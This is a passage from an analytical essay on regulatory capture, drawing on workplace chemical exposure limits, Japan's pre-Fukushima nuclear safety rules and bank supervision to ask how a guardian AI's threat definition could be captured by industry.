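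Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office from 2009 to 2012 and was involved in thousands of rules, was more sceptical. One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Car companies strenuously opposed it, and officials expected it to cost more than $600 million a year. By his account, officials issued it because they thought it would do more good than harm.

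He was judging work he had taken part in, and he chose his own examples, so his list cannot show how often officials act this way. Carpenter replied that such rules were mostly not what Stigler had in mind. But he agreed that many regulations do not fit Stigler's theory, and noted that large firms spent heavily to fight environmental laws that gave them some advantage over smaller competitors.

Officials can sincerely believe in a rule because of what they have heard and from whom. Sunstein called this "epistemic capture", meaning that what officials believe is false or only part of the truth. If an industry supplied most of what they heard, officials could serve that industry without any threat or promise.

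The economist Andrei Shleifer added ignorance, ideology and narrow incentives to the causes of bad policy. His most relevant example for an agency that deals with hazards is American firefighting. Between 1987 and 2017 the number of fires fell by 43 per cent while the number of firefighters rose by 54 per cent. Firefighters now also race ambulances to medical emergencies, which Shleifer says saves few or no lives. In his view, people who misunderstood the evidence introduced the practice, and firefighters' unions now make it impossible to end. If he is right, a mistaken response to danger created a group with an interest in defending it.

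### Competing over what counts as dangerous

Peltzman modelled prices, but much of his reasoning also applies to safety thresholds. Suppose a committee must decide how much of a chemical a factory may release, and the manufacturer wants a higher limit than the neighbours do. If both can reward or punish the politicians who oversee the committee, the limit will probably fall between what they each want. As with prices, the manufacturer may accept a limit that gives the neighbours real protection and still keep most of what it wanted.

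Other parties will usually have a stake too, such as companies that sell a safer substitute or make filters and would gain from a strict limit. Dudley recalls the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers in the early twentieth-century American South. Baptists campaigned publicly for laws against selling liquor on Sundays, and bootleggers quietly supported them because the laws removed legal competition. The same kind of alliance could form over a guardian AI's threat definition if scientists sincerely feared a technology and a company wanted its rival's version of it on the list. The company's support would not prove the scientists wrong. Sunstein makes this point about regulation in general, arguing that judging a rule requires looking at its costs and benefits as well as at who asked for it.

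The regulated industry can therefore lose, most likely soon after a disaster, when the issue is prominent and somebody can build a reputation by acting on it. It has a better chance of winning later, when a committee revises a measurement method or considers an exemption that hardly anyone outside the industry understands. An observer who checked only whether the original law passed despite the industry's objections could miss most of the industry's influence.

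Some of the pressures that ended airline regulation would be weaker for rare dangers. Passengers paid the cost of the CAB's rules with every ticket, and reformers could point to cheaper flights within a single state. People who face a small chance of a catastrophe see no comparable charge when a threshold is badly drawn, and there may be no place with a better threshold for comparison. Becker's limit on waste depends on the losers noticing their losses. Even for airlines, where the losses were easy to see, deregulation came forty years after the CAB's creation, and Congress had the power to repeal the rules. A global enforcer's threat definition would need a comparable means of repeal to be corrected in the same way.

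Competition between groups also does little good if only one of them has the facts. Airline passengers can see ticket prices, but workers who breathe in a solvent cannot tell whether it will damage their livers in twenty years, and its manufacturer may be the only party that has tested it.

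## Workplace chemical limits: depending on industry for the evidence

A Threshold Limit Value (TLV) is the amount of a chemical in workplace air that nearly all workers can supposedly breathe, day after day, for a working lifetime without harm. Most TLVs are averages over an eight-hour shift, in parts per million (ppm) or milligrams per cubic metre. A committee of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), an association of specialists in workplace health hazards, has issued them since 1946. ACGIH's first members were government officials, but it is a private body with no formal tie to the US government.

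*Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) names 14 countries, from Norway to Japan, where ACGIH's threshold limit values (TLVs) had strongly influenced exposure limits. After the US Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, almost the entire 1968 TLV list became enforceable federal law. British Columbia still requires employers to keep exposures within ACGIH's limits unless WorkSafeBC, its workplace safety agency, decides otherwise, according to the agency's *2025 New or Revised ACGIH Threshold Limit Values and B.C. Exposure Limits* (2025).

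ACGIH maintains that it does not set standards. In a statement included in *Permissible Exposure Limits*, the tables of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), it describes TLVs as guidelines to help hygienists make decisions. The committee could therefore see its work as scientific advice, while chemical companies had good reason to treat the same numbers as future law.

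### Why the committee needed the companies

Before 1971 no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry. State and local agencies had few staff, little money and hardly any laboratories. University specialists relied on companies for research funds, consulting work and jobs for their students. Companies had produced most of the data on what happened to exposed workers, and no law required them to share it.

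This is information dependence, a regulator's reliance on the regulated party for the facts it needs to judge that party. It can arise without bribes, threats or even a friendly official. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, a toxicologist at the US Public Health Service, complained about it openly. In 1964 he tried announcing proposed changes in advance to get companies to respond, and their data led to nine of that year's 23 new entries. He told the chemical manufacturers' association that the committee had never had a significant amount of voluntary data from industry in the 13 years he could remember. Five years later he described the industry's contribution on new substances as "pathetic".

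Companies had legal reasons to withhold data. In 1968 the committee invited them to deposit data anonymously with an industry research foundation, but an association of industrial physicians had already noticed that lawyers in damage suits might subpoena the files. Stokinger recalled that the scheme produced little of value.

The companies also had reasons to be selective about what they did send. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, quote a 1966 DuPont memo on the importance of reporting data that ACGIH could use, particularly where DuPont considered a limit "too low", meaning too strict. Suppose a company has ten studies of a solvent, four of which find harm near the current limit, and it sends the committee only the other six. The committee will be misled about the solvent's risks even if all six are honest work.

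### What Castleman and Ziem counted

Barry Castleman and Grace Ziem, two independent consultants in occupational health, reviewed the 1986 edition of the *Documentation*, which covered just under 600 chemicals and explained ACGIH's basis for each limit. Wherever the text cited an unpublished company letter, report or conversation, they judged whether that source had been important in setting the limit or in deciding whether the chemical caused cancer. They used no fixed criteria because the evidence varied so much between chemicals, and they accepted that other experts would have produced slightly different lists.

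They concluded that unpublished company communications had been important for 89 substances and the only basis for another 15, a total of 104, or more than a sixth of the list. For 25 of the 89, the *Documentation* named a person but not the company he worked for, so they traced employers through old directories, publications and calls to retired committee members.

Castleman and Ziem then looked for the evidence, searching the committee's surviving files at a federal research institute. In 1985 the New Jersey Department of Health had also asked ACGIH and the companies for the references on 67 substances. Written copies of far less than half the material turned up. Of the 17 companies approached, nine sent old documents or commented on their work, while Dow Chemical sent nothing. Stokinger admitted that some of the information had reached him only by telephone.

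Some of what Castleman and Ziem found was alarming. The *Documentation* reported that many years of observation in the rubber industry had revealed no adverse effects from breathing zinc stearate dust. B.F. Goodrich, the source of that statement, had thrown away the correspondence and said that nobody had carried out an organised study of the workers. For an iron compound, the *Documentation* cited a DuPont experiment in which none of six rats died, but DuPont's report showed that the testicles of all six had shrunk. Castleman and Ziem could not establish whether DuPont had told the committee about the shrinkage.

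The count measures how many limits rested on evidence that outsiders couldn't check, not how many were too loose. A company's unpublished study can be sound, but nobody, including later members of the committee, could tell which ones were.

### Company employees as authors

The committee came to depend more on industry from 1970, when Dow's toxicologists V. K. Rowe and Theodore Torkelson joined its work as industry liaisons. The DuPont hygienist James Morgan followed in 1972. Minutes show that the committee gave them primary responsibility for drafting the case for particular limits, often on their own employers' products. In a fuller count in 1994, Castleman and Ziem found that the committee had assigned Torkelson more than 40 Dow products, and Morgan and a colleague another 20 made by DuPont. Torkelson and Morgan also made up half of a four-member subcommittee on substances that cause cancer.

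ACGIH replied to such criticism that the whole committee approved every limit, and it listed the company men as consultants without an official vote. In practice, the drafter had a great deal of power. A typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, and the members were unpaid volunteers with their own drafts to write. Not all of them received the supporting studies in advance. To challenge a draft, a member would have had to find out in his spare time what its author had left out.

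The sharpest complaint came from a long-serving member, the Massachusetts health official Hervey Elkins, who wrote to Stokinger on retiring in 1975. He had been taken aback by the proposed limit of 100 ppm for ethylene glycol, a level that seated volunteers had found intolerable within minutes or seconds, and he believed an industry representative had recommended it. He added that most of the other industry representatives had also proposed limits that were much too high, in many cases well above the levels at which their own companies took action in their plants.

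A company that set a stricter limit for its own workers could still benefit from a looser TLV. The TLV applied to the company's customers too, whose equipment might be worse, and a strict one could cost it sales. When a sick worker sued, a manufacturer could also argue that it had expected exposures to stay below the TLV and had therefore considered the product safe. The higher the TLV, the more exposures this defence covered. Castleman and Ziem trace the defence to 1935, when a group of industrialists planned to create approved dust standards, partly to protect themselves against injury suits.

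### Leaded petrol and vinyl chloride

The clearest example of the committee acting on a company's word concerns two lead compounds used as petrol additives. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lowering the limit for both from 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre. On 1 April A. L. Linch, a DuPont employee, reported that workers with average exposures as high as 0.121 for one compound and 0.179 for the other had urinary lead levels not significantly above "a high normal". The committee met over the next two days and decided to raise the limits instead, to 0.10 and 0.15. Castleman and Ziem found no written version of the report and think Linch probably gave it by telephone. The *Documentation* never mentioned that Linch worked for DuPont.

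In 1961, when the limit for vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, was 500 ppm, Torkelson and two co-authors published animal tests showing effects at 100 ppm and recommended a limit of 50 ppm. An Esso scientist later urged the committee to adopt that figure, and it proposed to do so. Stokinger then met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that, judging by industrial experience, 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson now advised waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change. In 1971 it cut the limit to 200 ppm, relying on unpublished Dow findings of liver problems in workers.

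In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of a rare liver cancer. OSHA imposed a limit of 1 ppm that year, and the industry met it and kept growing. The committee, on which Torkelson was responsible for vinyl chloride, chose 5 ppm in 1977. Company scientists had thus twice supplied the evidence for a stricter limit, but companies had also delayed one for years. Dow maintained that it had had an internal limit of 50 ppm since 1961, although its own data showed that it sometimes exceeded this.

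Castleman and Ziem give several other comparisons between TLVs and limits set by public authorities. The figures in the table are those in force when they wrote.

| Substance | ACGIH's limit | Official limit | How many times looser ACGIH's limit was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride | 5 ppm | 1 ppm (OSHA, 1974) | 5 |
| Dimethyl sulphate | 0.1 ppm | 0.01 ppm (West Germany, 1971) | 10 |
| Inorganic lead | 0.15 mg/m³ | 0.05 mg/m³ (OSHA, 1978) | 3 |
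| Benzene | 10 ppm | 1 ppm (OSHA, 1987) | 10 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 2 fibres/cm³ | 0.2 fibres/cm³ (OSHA, 1986) | 10 |

The table covers notorious substances that regulators had singled out, so it cannot show that TLVs were generally looser than government limits. For many other chemicals the TLV was stricter, because OSHA was still enforcing the 1968 list and ACGIH had since tightened its own. A loose limit also does not prove that companies caused it. Egilman and Reinert, in *The Origin and Development of the Asbestos Threshold Limit Value*, argue that the asbestos limit was known to be inadequate when first proposed but did not change until 1971, and they blame scientific indifference as well as corporate influence.

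The case for capture is still fairly strong under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The DuPont memo is evidence of intent, although from only one company, and the drafting assignments show repeated action. The weakest part of the case is harm to the public, which depends on what each limit would have been without the companies' help. It is also hard to say whether the capture was strong or weak. Even a lax limit probably protected some workers who would otherwise have had no limit at all, but it could also help a company defeat workers' claims in court.

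### Was there an alternative?

Stokinger and Elkins both replied to the 1988 study in the journal that had published it, Stokinger under the title "Threshold Limit Values: Any Alternative?" He had argued in 1969 that industry alone was responsible for producing data on its own products, because government had no facilities to test them all. The committee's budget in the 1980s was $30,000 a year, or about $50 for each substance on the list, and it spent most of the money on travel and hotels. Without company data, the committee would often have had no basis for a limit.

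That justifies accepting the data, but not letting a manufacturer's employee write the assessment or failing to keep a copy of the evidence, both of which were easy to fix.

ACGIH's response to the study was disappointing. In their 1994 follow-up, Castleman and Ziem reported that the new edition of the *Documentation* had dropped the citations to unpublished company communications and cited only published literature. But for 85 per cent of the substances whose texts were revised in 1991, the committee had not reviewed the limit itself in the previous five years. Limits based on company letters stayed in place, and readers could no longer see their source. One member who revised the text on ethylene oxide recommended reviewing its limit in light of what he or she had found, but the committee voted the proposal down.

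OSHA tried to replace its old limits by adopting the 1987 TLVs for about 350 substances. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported the rule, while government scientists objected that the TLVs for 98 substances were not protective enough. Other industry groups challenged the rule in court and won in 1992, which restored the old limits. So the 1968 list had become hard to correct even when the regulator and the largest chemical companies agreed on a replacement.

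### How the committee works now

ACGIH has since fixed some of these problems. Its *TLV/BEI Development Process* requires anyone who submits an unpublished study to give written permission for the association to use it, cite it and release it to any third party who asks. The committee now considers only health and exposure, whereas in 1948 it openly weighed health against the expense to industry. The *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000) requires members to declare employers, clients, grants and investments, and allows them to withdraw from discussing, voting on or writing about a substance.

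ACGIH's *Scientific Committees Operations Manual* (2024) adds that academics and government employees must make up a majority of each committee, and that hiding a conflict is grounds for immediate removal. But it warns that excluding a member with a significant conflict may not be in the committee's interest, because that member may know a great deal about the substance. In that case, the chair should reduce the conflict while letting the member participate as much as possible. The old dependence therefore persists, since the member with the conflict may also be the best informed.

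Secrecy is the larger weakness. According to ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for Chemical Substances Committee (TLV®-CS) Handbook* (2025), subcommittee chairs still assign an author to draft the case for each limit, and colleagues review the draft before the full committee votes. ACGIH does not name the author. It also keeps members' declarations confidential, closes its meetings to the public and omits vote counts from the minutes. Castleman and Ziem could show who had drafted what only because some old minutes had survived in government files. An outsider could not repeat their count today.

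ACGIH has continued to rely on unpublished work. Smith and Perfetti (2019) examined the 145 substances or groups of substances for which ACGIH set or reviewed limits between 2008 and 2018, and reported that many of the supporting studies were unpublished or had not been peer reviewed.

### The price of an honest report

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) presents an economic model of one way in which information gives a company power. In the model, a regulator can hide its findings from the politicians it reports to. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works.

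Congress wants a service from a company whose costs are either $90 million or $100 million. Only the company knows which. Congress needs the service either way, so it offers $100 million, and a company with the lower costs keeps $10 million. Economists call this an information rent, because the company earns it only by knowing something Congress does not. An agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It can report the proof or hide it, but cannot forge it. If it reports the proof, Congress pays $90 million and the rent disappears. The company would therefore spend up to $10 million to keep the agency quiet.

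Not all of that would reach the official as something of value. Bribery is illegal, so the company may have to offer a future job or some other indirect favour, which costs it more than the official gains. Suppose each dollar it spends is worth ten cents to the official. The most it can offer is then worth $1 million. Congress can keep the official honest by making a truthful report worth at least as much:

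*R* ≥ *kG*

Here *R* is the reward for reporting, *G* is the company's gain from silence, and *k* is the fraction of a payment that reaches the official as value. If *G* is $10 million and *k* is 0.1, the reward must be at least $1 million. Congress pays the reward only when the agency finds proof, and saves $10 million each time.

Congress could also make silence less valuable. Suppose it pays $50 million plus half of the company's actual bill. A high-cost company still receives $100 million, but a low-cost one receives $95 million and keeps only $5 million, so the necessary reward falls to $500,000. But the company then keeps only half of anything it saves, so it has less reason to cut costs. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the threat of capture pushes governments towards weaker incentives of this kind.

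Laffont and Tirole's model also departs from Stigler's theory, in which regulation goes to whoever can pay most for it. In their model, a group's power depends not only on its willingness to pay but also on whether it benefits from keeping politicians ignorant, because the favour an agency can sell is to withhold what it knows. Neighbours of a factory who want a finding published have no comparable favour to buy from an agency that would publish it anyway.

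The TLV committee came close to a worst case. Its members were volunteers, so *R* was little more than professional pride. Dow already paid a legal salary to any employee of its own on the committee, so it did not need indirect payments, and *k* could be much nearer to 1 than to 0.1. For a guardian AI, *G* might be the main problem. If the AI's threat definition lets it only ban a product worldwide or leave it alone, one finding could decide whether a company survives, and no realistic reward would match those stakes.

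Much of the time, however, the committee passed on what companies told it because doing its own research would have cost too much, not because it had damaging evidence to hide. *A Theory of Soft Capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2017) models this situation. The company supplies a free but less accurate substitute for the regulator's own research, and the regulator uses it to save money. Neither side does the other a favour, since their interests happen to coincide. A larger research budget might make the regulator less reliant on the substitute.

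### Too much information

A company can also gain control over a regulator's decisions by burdening it with excessive information. Wagner (2010) calls this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Her main examples are pollution and toxic chemical rules at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

American law requires an agency to consider everything it receives on a proposed rule, and puts almost no limit on how much anyone can send. A well-funded company can keep sending letters, technical comments, petitions and appeals, and requesting meetings, for as long as the rule can still be changed. Suppose it submits 5,000 pages and a specialist can check 100 a day. The agency needs 50 days of a specialist's time to check them, and so does any environmental group that wants to respond. The group runs out of money first. Once it drops out, nobody outside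 the agency points out which pages are wrong or irrelevant, and the overstretched staff hear mainly from the company.

Wagner blames what she calls filter failure, meaning that the law gives people no reason to select and condense what they submit. She argues that information capture can defeat officials determined to resist it, and can happen even when nobody intends it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the unintended version would not be capture, because no industry set out to cause it, but the resulting rule could be just as lopsided.

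Her proposed remedies include citizen and scientific advisory panels, a period in which agency experts can draft a rule free from lobbying and lawsuits, and setting rival companies against one another so that each exposes the others' weak arguments. She would also have judges defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups had participated vigorously. ACGIH already has a crude filter: it accepts comments during two fixed periods a year and limits each submission to ten pages, excluding appendices.

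Withholding evidence and flooding a regulator with it require different remedies, and a remedy for one can cause the other. A law forcing companies to hand over every study would have helped Stokinger in 1964, but it might also have overwhelmed a committee that had $30,000 a year and no research staff. The same problem could arise with AI, because developers hold much of the evidence about what their systems can do. A body that defines hazards needs the power to demand particular facts and enough in-house expertise to know which ones to demand. Without that expertise, it may rely on the industry for its reasoning as well as its data, as Japan's nuclear regulators did when they had electric utilities draft the regulators' reasons for leaving a danger out of the safety rules.

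## Japan's nuclear safety guidelines: deciding which accidents need not be considered

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs electricity to pump cooling water through it. A plant normally takes this electricity from the grid and has diesel generators in case the grid fails. If both fail, which engineers call a station blackout, the plant has only its batteries.

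Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, the government's advisory body on reactor safety, defined the hazards that plant designers had to consider. In 1990 it endorsed a guideline under which designers did not have to allow for a long blackout. The following year it set up a working group to review the guideline, and utility staff took part.

In October 1992, according to The Japan Times, the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants needed no measures against blackouts longer than 30 minutes. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, replied that "sufficient safety will be secured" as long as operators controlled their plants properly, and cited the reliability of emergency power supplies. Kansai Electric Power said that the risk was extremely low and that the guideline need not cover it. The working group put TEPCO's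 text into its report, and the guideline remained unchanged.

The American committee on workplace chemicals had depended on companies for facts, whereas the Japanese secretariat asked utilities for arguments to support a conclusion it had already chosen, that a long loss of power need not be considered. It would have been more useful to ask how long each plant could survive without power. A utility that suspected its plant would not last long had no reason to say so when it was asked only to explain why the risk did not matter.

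The request came to light only after the Fukushima accident, when Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission of inquiry, NAIIC. In its English summary, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), NAIIC said it had to use its legal powers to get the evidence because officials had not responded to several requests. The summary blames the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the main regulator at the time of the accident, but NISA did not yet exist in 1992. NAIIC's full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, correctly names the Nuclear Safety Commission. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission in 2011, apologised that it had let power companies help with the drafting.

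### Why a long blackout looked improbable

TEPCO's argument from reliability works only if power supplies fail independently. Suppose a plant has two generators and each fails to start once in every 100 times it is needed. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will fail once in 10,000 times, which a committee might reasonably ignore. But suppose they are in the same basement, and a flood disables both once in every 1,000 times they are needed. The chance of losing both is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times as high, and more reliable generators would barely reduce it.

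Fukushima Daiichi had this weakness. Its outside power lines came from only two stations, and at Unit 3 the diesel generators and all the main switchboards were in the basements of two adjacent buildings. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake knocked out both stations. The diesel generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami flooded almost all of them, along with pumps and switchboards. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries. By TEPCO's analysis, core damage began at Unit 1 a little over three hours after the wave. Unit 3 followed on 13 March and Unit 2 on 14 March. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

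The omission also limited what people at the plant could do. TEPCO's emergency manual assumed that operators could read their instruments, which was impossible without power. They had no instructions or proper training for using Unit 1's backup cooling system in those conditions, and they worked by torchlight from a manual with missing diagrams. NAIIC concluded that, with so little preparation, nobody could have changed the course of events once all power was lost.

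After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American regulators ordered every US nuclear plant to keep equipment and train staff for a total loss of power. NISA knew about the order but did not tell the utilities what it required. NAIIC thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had done so and TEPCO had acted on the information.

### Accidents left to the companies

The Safety Commission also left severe accidents, those beyond what a plant's designers had planned for, largely to the utilities. In 1991 one of its panels said that preparing for them was a matter of the operators' own expertise and that regulators should not dictate the details. The utilities then planned only for accidents with causes inside the plant, such as an operator's mistake, even though Japan has frequent earthquakes and tsunamis.

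Ordinary safety equipment had to meet legal standards of strength, but the voluntary equipment for severe accidents did not, and some of it was weaker. An earthquake could therefore destroy the emergency equipment before the ordinary equipment it was meant to replace.

Madarame's testimony to the inquiry suggests that the Safety Commission often began with the conclusion it needed. He conceded that the standards had been written so that companies could build plants. He cited a 1964 guideline for choosing sites, which required applicants to consider a "hypothetical accident" worse than anything engineers thought technically possible. The Fukushima accident released far more radioactive material than that hypothetical one.

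### New earthquake rules for old reactors

When TEPCO applied to build the first three units at Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s, it designed them for ground acceleration of up to 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. NAIIC called this remarkably low. In 2006 the Safety Commission revised its earthquake guideline, and NISA asked the utilities to check their existing plants against it. But no law required "back-fitting", or bringing old reactors up to new standards.

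In March 2008 TEPCO reported that Unit 5 could withstand 600 gal. It had checked the reactor building and only seven of the many other important installations, but NISA accepted the report the next year. The final reports were due in June 2009. TEPCO privately moved the date to January 2016, although its calculations had already shown that many parts needed strengthening. It had done none of that work on Units 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. NISA knew that TEPCO was running late and tacitly allowed it, which in effect gave the old reactors an unwritten exemption.

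It is uncertain how much this delay contributed to the disaster. NAIIC suspected that the earthquake had damaged Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived, while TEPCO blamed the tsunami alone, and nobody could get inside the unit to check. The final reports should also have covered tsunami risks, so even if TEPCO was right, finishing them on time might have exposed the plant's vulnerability to a tsunami.

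### Who wrote the tsunami method

NISA decided how high a tsunami a plant should withstand by relying on a professional body's method, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). Engineers first model the earthquakes behind past tsunamis and check that the model reproduces the recorded wave heights. They then simulate many possible earthquakes, varying their position, angle and other features, and design for the highest wave. The design wave was on average twice as high as the historical tsunamis, so the method was not obviously lax.

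The weakness of the tsunami assessment method was its choice of earthquakes. For each stretch of the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast, engineers started from the largest earthquake on record there. The Science Council of Japan noted that the method covered past tsunamis with broadly reliable height records. Engineers could run thousands of simulations without testing an earthquake much larger than any on record for that stretch.

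Better evidence soon followed. 失敗学会, a Japanese association for the study of failures, reports that in 2002 a government research body estimated a 20 per cent chance of a magnitude 8.2 earthquake within 30 years somewhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. At a steady rate, that is about 0.7 per cent a year, or roughly once in 135 years. The chance for any single plant was lower, but the danger still needed further study before it could be dismissed.

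The committee that wrote the method had close links to the industry, although accounts differ on how close. The Associated Press (2011) reported that 22 of its 35 members had strong ties to nuclear power. *Power industry formulated tsunami guidelines for N-plants* (2011), from the politically partisan Japan Press Weekly, counted 12 power company employees among 41 members. The two figures may be compatible, since a university engineer can have ties to an industry without working for it, and the membership may have changed. The published list of members does not give their employers.

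The president of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers defended the committee in a 2011 statement, *土木学会原子力土木委員会津波評価部会策定の報告書「原子力発電所の津波評価技術」について*. He accepted that many members came from utilities, but said they were safety specialists who contributed practical knowledge, and that the method was too objective to leave room for vested interests. That is a fair defence of the simulations, but it is less convincing for the choice of which earthquakes to simulate. Members had to use judgement there, and a stricter choice could cost their employers a great deal of money. The committee's chairman, the tsunami researcher Nobuo Shuto, told the Associated Press that it was easy to complain about an underestimate but "we just don't know".

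NAIIC was harsher, finding that the power companies had been improperly involved and that NISA had adopted the method without checking whether it was valid. It also accused TEPCO of using probability selectively. The company cited the low estimated frequency of large tsunamis as a reason not to build defences, but when others proposed using probabilities to assess safety, it objected that such methods were too uncertain.

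A timeline by TEPCO (2011) shows that the company had referred the government forecast, and evidence of a huge tsunami in the year 869, back to the civil engineers' society. TEPCO's own survey had found no deposits from that tsunami in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, so the evidence was mixed. But TEPCO was seeking advice from a committee that included its own staff, and it built no new defences in the meantime. The committee's membership list for July 2025, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *委員/常時参加者構成* (2025), still includes staff from TEPCO and at least three other power companies, alongside many academics.

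### Why the inquiry called it capture

NAIIC called the relationship between the utilities and their regulators "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". In its view, the utilities in practice controlled the regulators who were supposed to control them.

The government had put safety officials inside organisations that promoted nuclear power. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and the secretariat that sent the 1992 request was part of the Science and Technology Agency. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018) says the government set up that agency in the 1950s to help promote the industry. Bernstein had warned in 1961 that regulation and promotion could merge when a technology was new. In Japan they had been combined for half a century. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told the inquiry that a single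 American body had once done both jobs, and that the United States had separated them because combining them prevented strict regulation.

Lawsuits gave utilities and regulators a reason to resist new rules. Opponents of nuclear power were challenging reactors in court, and stricter rules would have undermined the claim, which utilities and regulators had always made, that those reactors were safe. When regulators began moving towards compulsory severe-accident measures in 2010, the utilities lobbied through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to slow the process. They wanted to avoid weakening their position in court and having to retrofit existing reactors.

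The builders of a guardian AI could have a similar motive. Adding a danger to its threat definition would amount to admitting that the system had been unsafe before. If the new entry covered something they already used or sold, they would also have to stop or get an exemption.

The regulators also knew less than the companies did. Soon after the accident began, NISA's head, Nobuaki Terasaka, left the prime minister's office for his agency because, as an administrator, he doubted his technical knowledge. Japanese officials typically rotated between posts, whereas specialists at the American regulator could spend a career on nuclear safety. Because of this rotation, an official who was strict with the utilities might next have to work for colleagues who promoted nuclear power. Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture* also describes a revolving door between NISA and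 the industry. NAIIC recommended a "no-return rule" to stop the new regulator's staff from going back to their old ministries.

At its own risk management meetings, TEPCO counted loss of public trust and lower reactor output as risks, but never a severe accident. The company explained that its nuclear division dealt with safety. When scientists published new evidence about tsunamis, managers treated it as a larger threat to the business rather than as a sign that a tsunami was more likely.

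Most of this meets Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, because the utilities set out to weaken or delay rules and repeatedly did so. Hindsight is also less of a problem here, because NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. Carnegie Endowment (2012) compared Japanese practice with international standards of the time and judged the accident preventable, which is a better test than looking at the outcome alone.

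The 1992 composition fits the definition less well, because officials asked for it and had their own reason to defend a guideline that their commission had already endorsed. A regulator that never admits a mistake could make the same omission without pressure from companies.

The capture was also probably not strong, despite the scale of the disaster. The equipment that regulations covered was sturdier than the equipment the utilities chose voluntarily, which suggests that the rules did some good. But TEPCO also used the rules as an excuse. After the accident, its president repeatedly said the company had followed "established standards" on tsunamis, meaning the method its own employees had helped to write.

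### What changed in 2012

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the Safety Commission. The government placed it under the Ministry of the Environment, away from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. New requirements followed in July 2013, including measures against terrorism and, for the first time, compulsory back-fitting, which makes existing plants meet new standards. The lack of such a requirement had allowed Fukushima Daiichi to avoid the 2006 earthquake rules.

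A review by the International Atomic Energy Agency in January 2016 found that regulation had improved, but that inspections and staff skills still needed strengthening. Philippe Jamet, the French regulator who led the review, said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted in any plant at any time, and that Japanese rules did not give them enough freedom to react quickly.

The sharpest criticism came from Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who had chaired NAIIC. In a 2018 article, he and Ninomiya called the changes cosmetic and said that the new authority had not shown enough independence or transparency. Parliament was supposed to supervise it, but the lower house had called the inquiry's members to only one hearing and did not set up an advisory board until 2017. Kurokawa was judging the response to his own recommendations, and some of his evidence comes from private remarks by unnamed experts. "Cosmetic"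 also seems too strong for a change that forced old reactors to meet new standards. By early 2018 only four reactors were running, while another nineteen had applied to restart. That does not prove that the regulator had become strict, since a court, rather than the regulator, halted the two reactors at Takahama in 2016.

### Was it "Made in Japan"?

Kurokawa doubted the reforms because he thought the deeper problem was a mindset. In his preface to the English summary, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced it to reflexive obedience, reluctance to question authority, "groupism" and insularity. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same.

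Nobuo Ikeda pointed out in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?* that the phrase does not appear in the Japanese preface. Kurokawa wrote there about nearly fifty years of one-party rule, and about companies and ministries that hired graduates in annual batches, promoted them by seniority and employed them for life. Ikeda, who runs a think tank and believes that Japan's response to radiation was excessive, accepted that the utilities had captured the government. But he argued that American power companies lobby even harder, and that if the Japanese character were to blame, everyone else could assume their own reactors were safe.

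The American record supports him. Understanding Society's *Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (2019) notes that critics have also accused the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of being captured by the industry. The American committee on chemical limits had also let industry do its drafting, which Japanese culture cannot explain.

Incentives also explain some of what Kurokawa called culture. He and Ninomiya point out that even highly skilled engineers in mid-career would struggle to move to another Japanese company. Someone who expects to spend forty years with one employer has a strong reason not to embarrass it, whatever their upbringing. A government can change hiring and promotion rules more easily than it can change a culture.

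Culture may still have played a part, despite Ikeda's objection. American regulators faced similar lobbying but still ordered plants to prepare for a total loss of power. Culture could explain the difference, but so could America's separate regulator or the attacks of 2001, and comparing two countries cannot settle which. Kurokawa and Ninomiya accept that groupthink and collusion can form in many places. Japan's regulators and utilities clearly shared a belief that their plants were already safe. Officials elsewhere have adopted an industry's confidence in itself under much less pressure from lawsuits or a parent ministry.

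## Bank supervision before 2008: cognitive and cultural capture

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators repeatedly accepted that banks' plans were safe, and many may have sincerely believed it. Some economists and lawyers blame cognitive capture, in which a regulator adopts the regulated group's view of reality without being bribed or pressured. The related idea of cultural capture attributes this to shared identity with the group, the group's status and social ties.

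### Deciding how risky a loan is

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners. Losses come out of capital before they reach depositors and the bank's lenders, so regulators require a minimum amount. Banks usually want a low minimum because the same capital can then support more lending and, in good years, more profit.

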